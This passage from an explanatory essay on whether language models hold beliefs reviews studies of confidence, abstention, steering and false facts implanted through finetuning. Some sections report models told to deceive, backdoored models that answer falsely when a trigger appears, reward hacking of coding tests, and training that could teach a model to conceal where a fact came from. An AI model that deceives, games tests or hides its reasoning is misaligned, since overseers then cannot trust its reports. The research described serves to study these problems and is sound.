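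Some of the 31% must also be sampling noise, since a share calculated from only 16 answers can easily be off by 0.1. A fairer version would keep only questions where the model already gets the first step right, and count a violation only when the drop is too large to be chance.

The rephrasing result is harder to dismiss, because a belief about who played Bond first shouldn't depend on how someone phrases the question. In smaller tests of nine other models, the average spread in consistency between wordings ranged from 0.25 to 0.68. The paper is inconsistent about how many facts were used and whether larger models do better. In its table, the spread rises from 0.25 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 0.63 for one with 70 billion.

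Treating consistency as a measure of belief also requires assuming that a model's answers vary because it is unsure about the world. Matta and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It can't hold at every temperature, because lowering the temperature makes the answers agree more without giving the model any new information.

### Whether confidence changes what a model does

A confidence score could predict a model's errors while playing no part in its decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (March 2026) tested this possibility with 1,000 SimpleQA questions turned into multiple choice. GPT-4o first had to choose one of four options, and token probability gave a measure of its confidence. It then saw the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining.

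GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It was as likely to answer as to abstain when its earlier confidence was about 77%, and an extra 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The question's general difficulty, its wording and the availability of relevant documents all predicted abstention much less well.

GPT-4o's decisions to decline questions are linked to its confidence scores, but only loosely. It declined more than half the questions, yet its accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.90 for its confidence. If the confidence scores followed bell curves and GPT-4o had answered the same number of questions, choosing those with the highest scores, about 94% of its answers would have been right.

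Prediction alone can't establish a cause, so the researchers next changed the confidence directly. They took 50 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They subtracted the model's average internal activity on the low-confidence questions from its average on the high-confidence ones. They then added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions.

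| Intervention | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Without the added activity, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. The change is large, but the added activity may not represent confidence in an answer. The researchers had ranked the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of *abstaining*, so the added activity could partly represent a general tendency to answer.

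The same problem affects their estimate that shifts in confidence account for 67% of the effect. They counted a fall in the probability of the "abstain" option as part of the shift in confidence, but that fall is nearly the same as abstaining less. A cleaner experiment would build the added activity from the first round, before the model could abstain. The researchers chose the second round because they wanted the signal the model uses when it decides.

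The other intervention changed the rule for answering instead of the confidence. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than a stated percentage sure, and varied that percentage from 0 to 100. Its earlier confidence and the stated threshold had about equal influence on whether it abstained. But GPT-4o did not simply compare the two numbers, because at 80% confidence it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%.

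Stated confidence also helped predict abstention, but it correlated with token-based confidence at only about 0.3 to 0.4. If both measure one belief, at least one measures it poorly. Gemma's activity just before it answered contained most of the information that could predict either score. That activity separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59, no better than the 0.62 for token-based confidence. A state can therefore guide a model's decisions without containing any hidden knowledge of the truth, just as a false belief can guide a person's.

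### How likely an answer is and how firmly a model would defend it

People sometimes argue hard for claims they think are false, and a single confidence score can mix up the two attitudes. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models for two ratings with each answer. The belief rating $b$ is how likely the answer is to be factually correct, and the commitment rating $c$ is how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. Both run from 0 to 1, and the belief-commitment gap is

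$$\Gamma = c - b$$

In one test, Qwen3-32B was instructed to give a false answer that seemed honest. Among the answers that a monitoring model flagged as deceptive, belief averaged 0.07 and commitment 0.44, a gap of about 0.36. When Qwen3-32B was also instructed to sound as certain as possible and report the highest confidence it could justify, commitment rose to 0.85 while belief stayed low, at 0.05. Some of that rise surely comes from the model following the instruction.

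The gap also appeared when nobody asked for a false answer. Two benchmarks put Qwen and another open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, in situations with pressure to mislead. In all eight comparisons, commitment to the flagged answers was higher than belief on average, by 0.03 to 0.31. For the other answers, belief was slightly higher than commitment in every comparison. The belief ratings for flagged answers mostly stayed low when the same model was given only the question and the answer in a new chat.

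In a sincere confident error, both ratings should be high and the gap between them near zero. Asad and colleagues tested something close to this case, using models that other researchers had trained to give false answers whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. For one of them, neither rating separated false answers from true ones better than chance. The gap can help detect an error only if the model rates its own answer as false.

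Both numbers are self-reports, as Asad and colleagues stress. A high commitment rating is the model's prediction of how well it could defend an answer, and the researchers did not argue with the models to test whether they would keep their answers.

### How much a belief moves

How strongly someone believes a claim is different from how easily they would change their mind. Suppose one coin has come up heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and nobody has ever tossed a second, possibly biased coin. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. Now both come up heads ten times in a row. If every possible bias was equally likely at the start, the chance of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is

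$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

| Coin | Before the ten heads | After the ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed 1,000 times | 50% | 50.5% |
| Never tossed | 50% | 91.7% |

The same evidence barely changes the first estimate but greatly changes the second. A confidence score records only the estimate before the evidence is seen. Calibration tests therefore could not distinguish two models that each give "Sean Connery" 90%, even though one might drop the answer after reading a single sentence about the 1954 television version while the other kept it.

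Measuring resistance requires supplying evidence and seeing how far the confidence moves. Bayes' rule gives the right size for the change. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two options, so the odds are 4 to 1, and an adviser is right 75% of the time. The adviser's agreement and disagreement should carry equal weight. Agreement multiplies the odds by three, to 12 to 1, or 92%, and disagreement divides them by three, to 4 to 3, or 57%.

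Kumaran and colleagues found that models stick to answers they have already chosen. They also found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave much more weight to advice that contradicted their answers than to advice that supported them. The models were therefore too likely to keep an initial answer but also too easily swayed by contradiction, so a single number cannot describe how much they resist changing their answers.

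A model that changes its answer when challenged has not necessarily changed its belief, either. A user who asks "Are you sure?" supplies almost no evidence about the question. In Lee's study, Qwen3-4B gave up some of its right answers after a challenge of that kind. It may have revised its estimate, or it may have learned in training that users who object usually want a different answer.

### Facts implanted by training

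Researchers rarely know how a model came to hold an ordinary error. They can avoid this problem by implanting a false fact themselves and then checking how deeply the model holds it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

The study compared three methods for implanting a false fact in a model. The first put a persuasive description of the false fact in the prompt. The second edited the parts of the model that store the fact. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the false fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

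Slocum and colleagues then looked for three signs of a real belief:

- The model uses the claim in related tasks, for example when it writes code for a smart oven or estimates what a bakery spends on maintaining its ovens.
- It keeps the claim under pressure, even when the prompt says it has just learned something false or a second model argues against the claim for four turns.
- Its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

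Editing generally did poorly. Prompting worked in related tasks, but models often abandoned the claim when challenged. Training on documents did well on all three when the claim was plausible. Having Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken its belief in the six implanted facts tested. Lee's model, by contrast, corrected far more of its ordinary errors when allowed to reason for longer, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

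Claims that contradict basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. The question of whether the model "really" believes the law has no good answer here, because its behaviour depends on the task.

The internal evidence was also mixed. A standard probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, usually classed the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained to find implanted falsehoods, detected most of them. It missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended, and three of five claims about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims, since the probe may have responded to quirks of the invented documents,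 which contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

Later results are more mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports early experiments in which implanted beliefs appeared reliably in answers to direct questions but often not in other tasks. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on documents that described exploiting loopholes in coding tests as acceptable. The model passed tests of belief depth like those above. But when it later learned to exploit such loopholes, it became more broadly misaligned than models without that training. The researchers had hoped the belief would have the opposite effect. Stating the same idea in the prompt during the later training prevented the problem. The implanted belief was partly about what is acceptable, so factual beliefs may behave differently.

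In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train Qwen3-8B to accept any fact that appears inside a special tag in its prompt. They counted a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the success rate rose from 9% before training to 86% after training with 10,000 facts.

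The acquired facts were easier to dislodge than those implanted one at a time. Models trained on a single fact did better in the hardest test, in which the user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted it, and only answers that survived both rounds counted. Further training that rewarded the model for not citing the tag improved its score under pressure. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that such training could teach a model to stop mentioning the tag without changing how much it believes the fact.

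### Whether models have beliefs

Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean that a model behaves as if the fact were true. This functional view has a long history in philosophy. Daniel Dennett, whose work Slocum and colleagues cite, held that a system has a belief if attributing the belief reliably predicts what it does. This view is useful because anyone can test it, and it doesn't require a model to be conscious or resemble a brain.

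The main difficulty with judging belief by behaviour is that pretending can produce the same behaviour, as when an actor playing a doctor says what a doctor would say. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point about implanted facts, which a model might adopt as part of a role or only in some contexts. More varied tests help, because a model that is pretending should eventually fail to keep up the pretence. But Sutradhar and Roger decline to claim belief when the fact concerns the model's own situation, since the model may be going along with what it was told.

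Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for a representation that marks statements as true or false. They set four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about settled questions that the model should be able to answer.
- Coherence: it treats "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as opposites, and gives two wordings of one claim the same value.
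- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write, so that changing it changes the output.

Meeting one standard isn't enough. In earlier work, the two philosophers examined probes that seemed to detect a model's beliefs with over 80% accuracy when tested on statements without negations. When they added statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on one set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that happened to coincide with truth in the original statements.

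On this account, Model B believes that Connery was the first screen Bond only if the representation that marks ordinary truths as true also marks this claim as true, and the model uses that representation when it answers. A high consistency score can't establish either condition. The steering experiment with Gemma is some evidence that a model uses a representation of confidence in an answer, rather than of truth in general. The first condition, uniformity, is more doubtful. Wang's probes for errors became less accurate on a different set of financial questions, and Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that even positive and negative statements about cities can be represented differently. They accept that models may have no representation that meets the standards, and think talk of beliefs would then not be very useful.

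Some critics deny that language models have beliefs. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a basic language model has no real knowledge, because fundamentally it only predicts how a text will continue. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still came to track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Predicting text could likewise lead a model to track the truth.

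A more practical objection is that, even if all of this is true, the word "belief" adds nothing useful. Forecasters can check the calibration of a weather model that gives a 70% chance of rain without asking whether the model believes it will rain. Similarly, someone deciding which of a chatbot's answers to verify needs to know how often answers with a given score are right, and a theory of belief would not improve the decision. The objection seems correct for that purpose, and none of the scoring rules or filters described earlier depends on models having beliefs.

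But predicted accuracy on one question leaves out much of what people want to know about an error. If Model B believes that Connery came first, the mistake should affect its other answers. The model should leave the 1954 *Casino Royale* out of a list of screen Bonds, mark a student's correct answer wrong, and reject Barry Nelson when a user suggests him without evidence. If "Sean Connery" is only the most likely continuation of one familiar question, the error may not appear in any of these tasks. The confidence score on the original question would be the same in either case.
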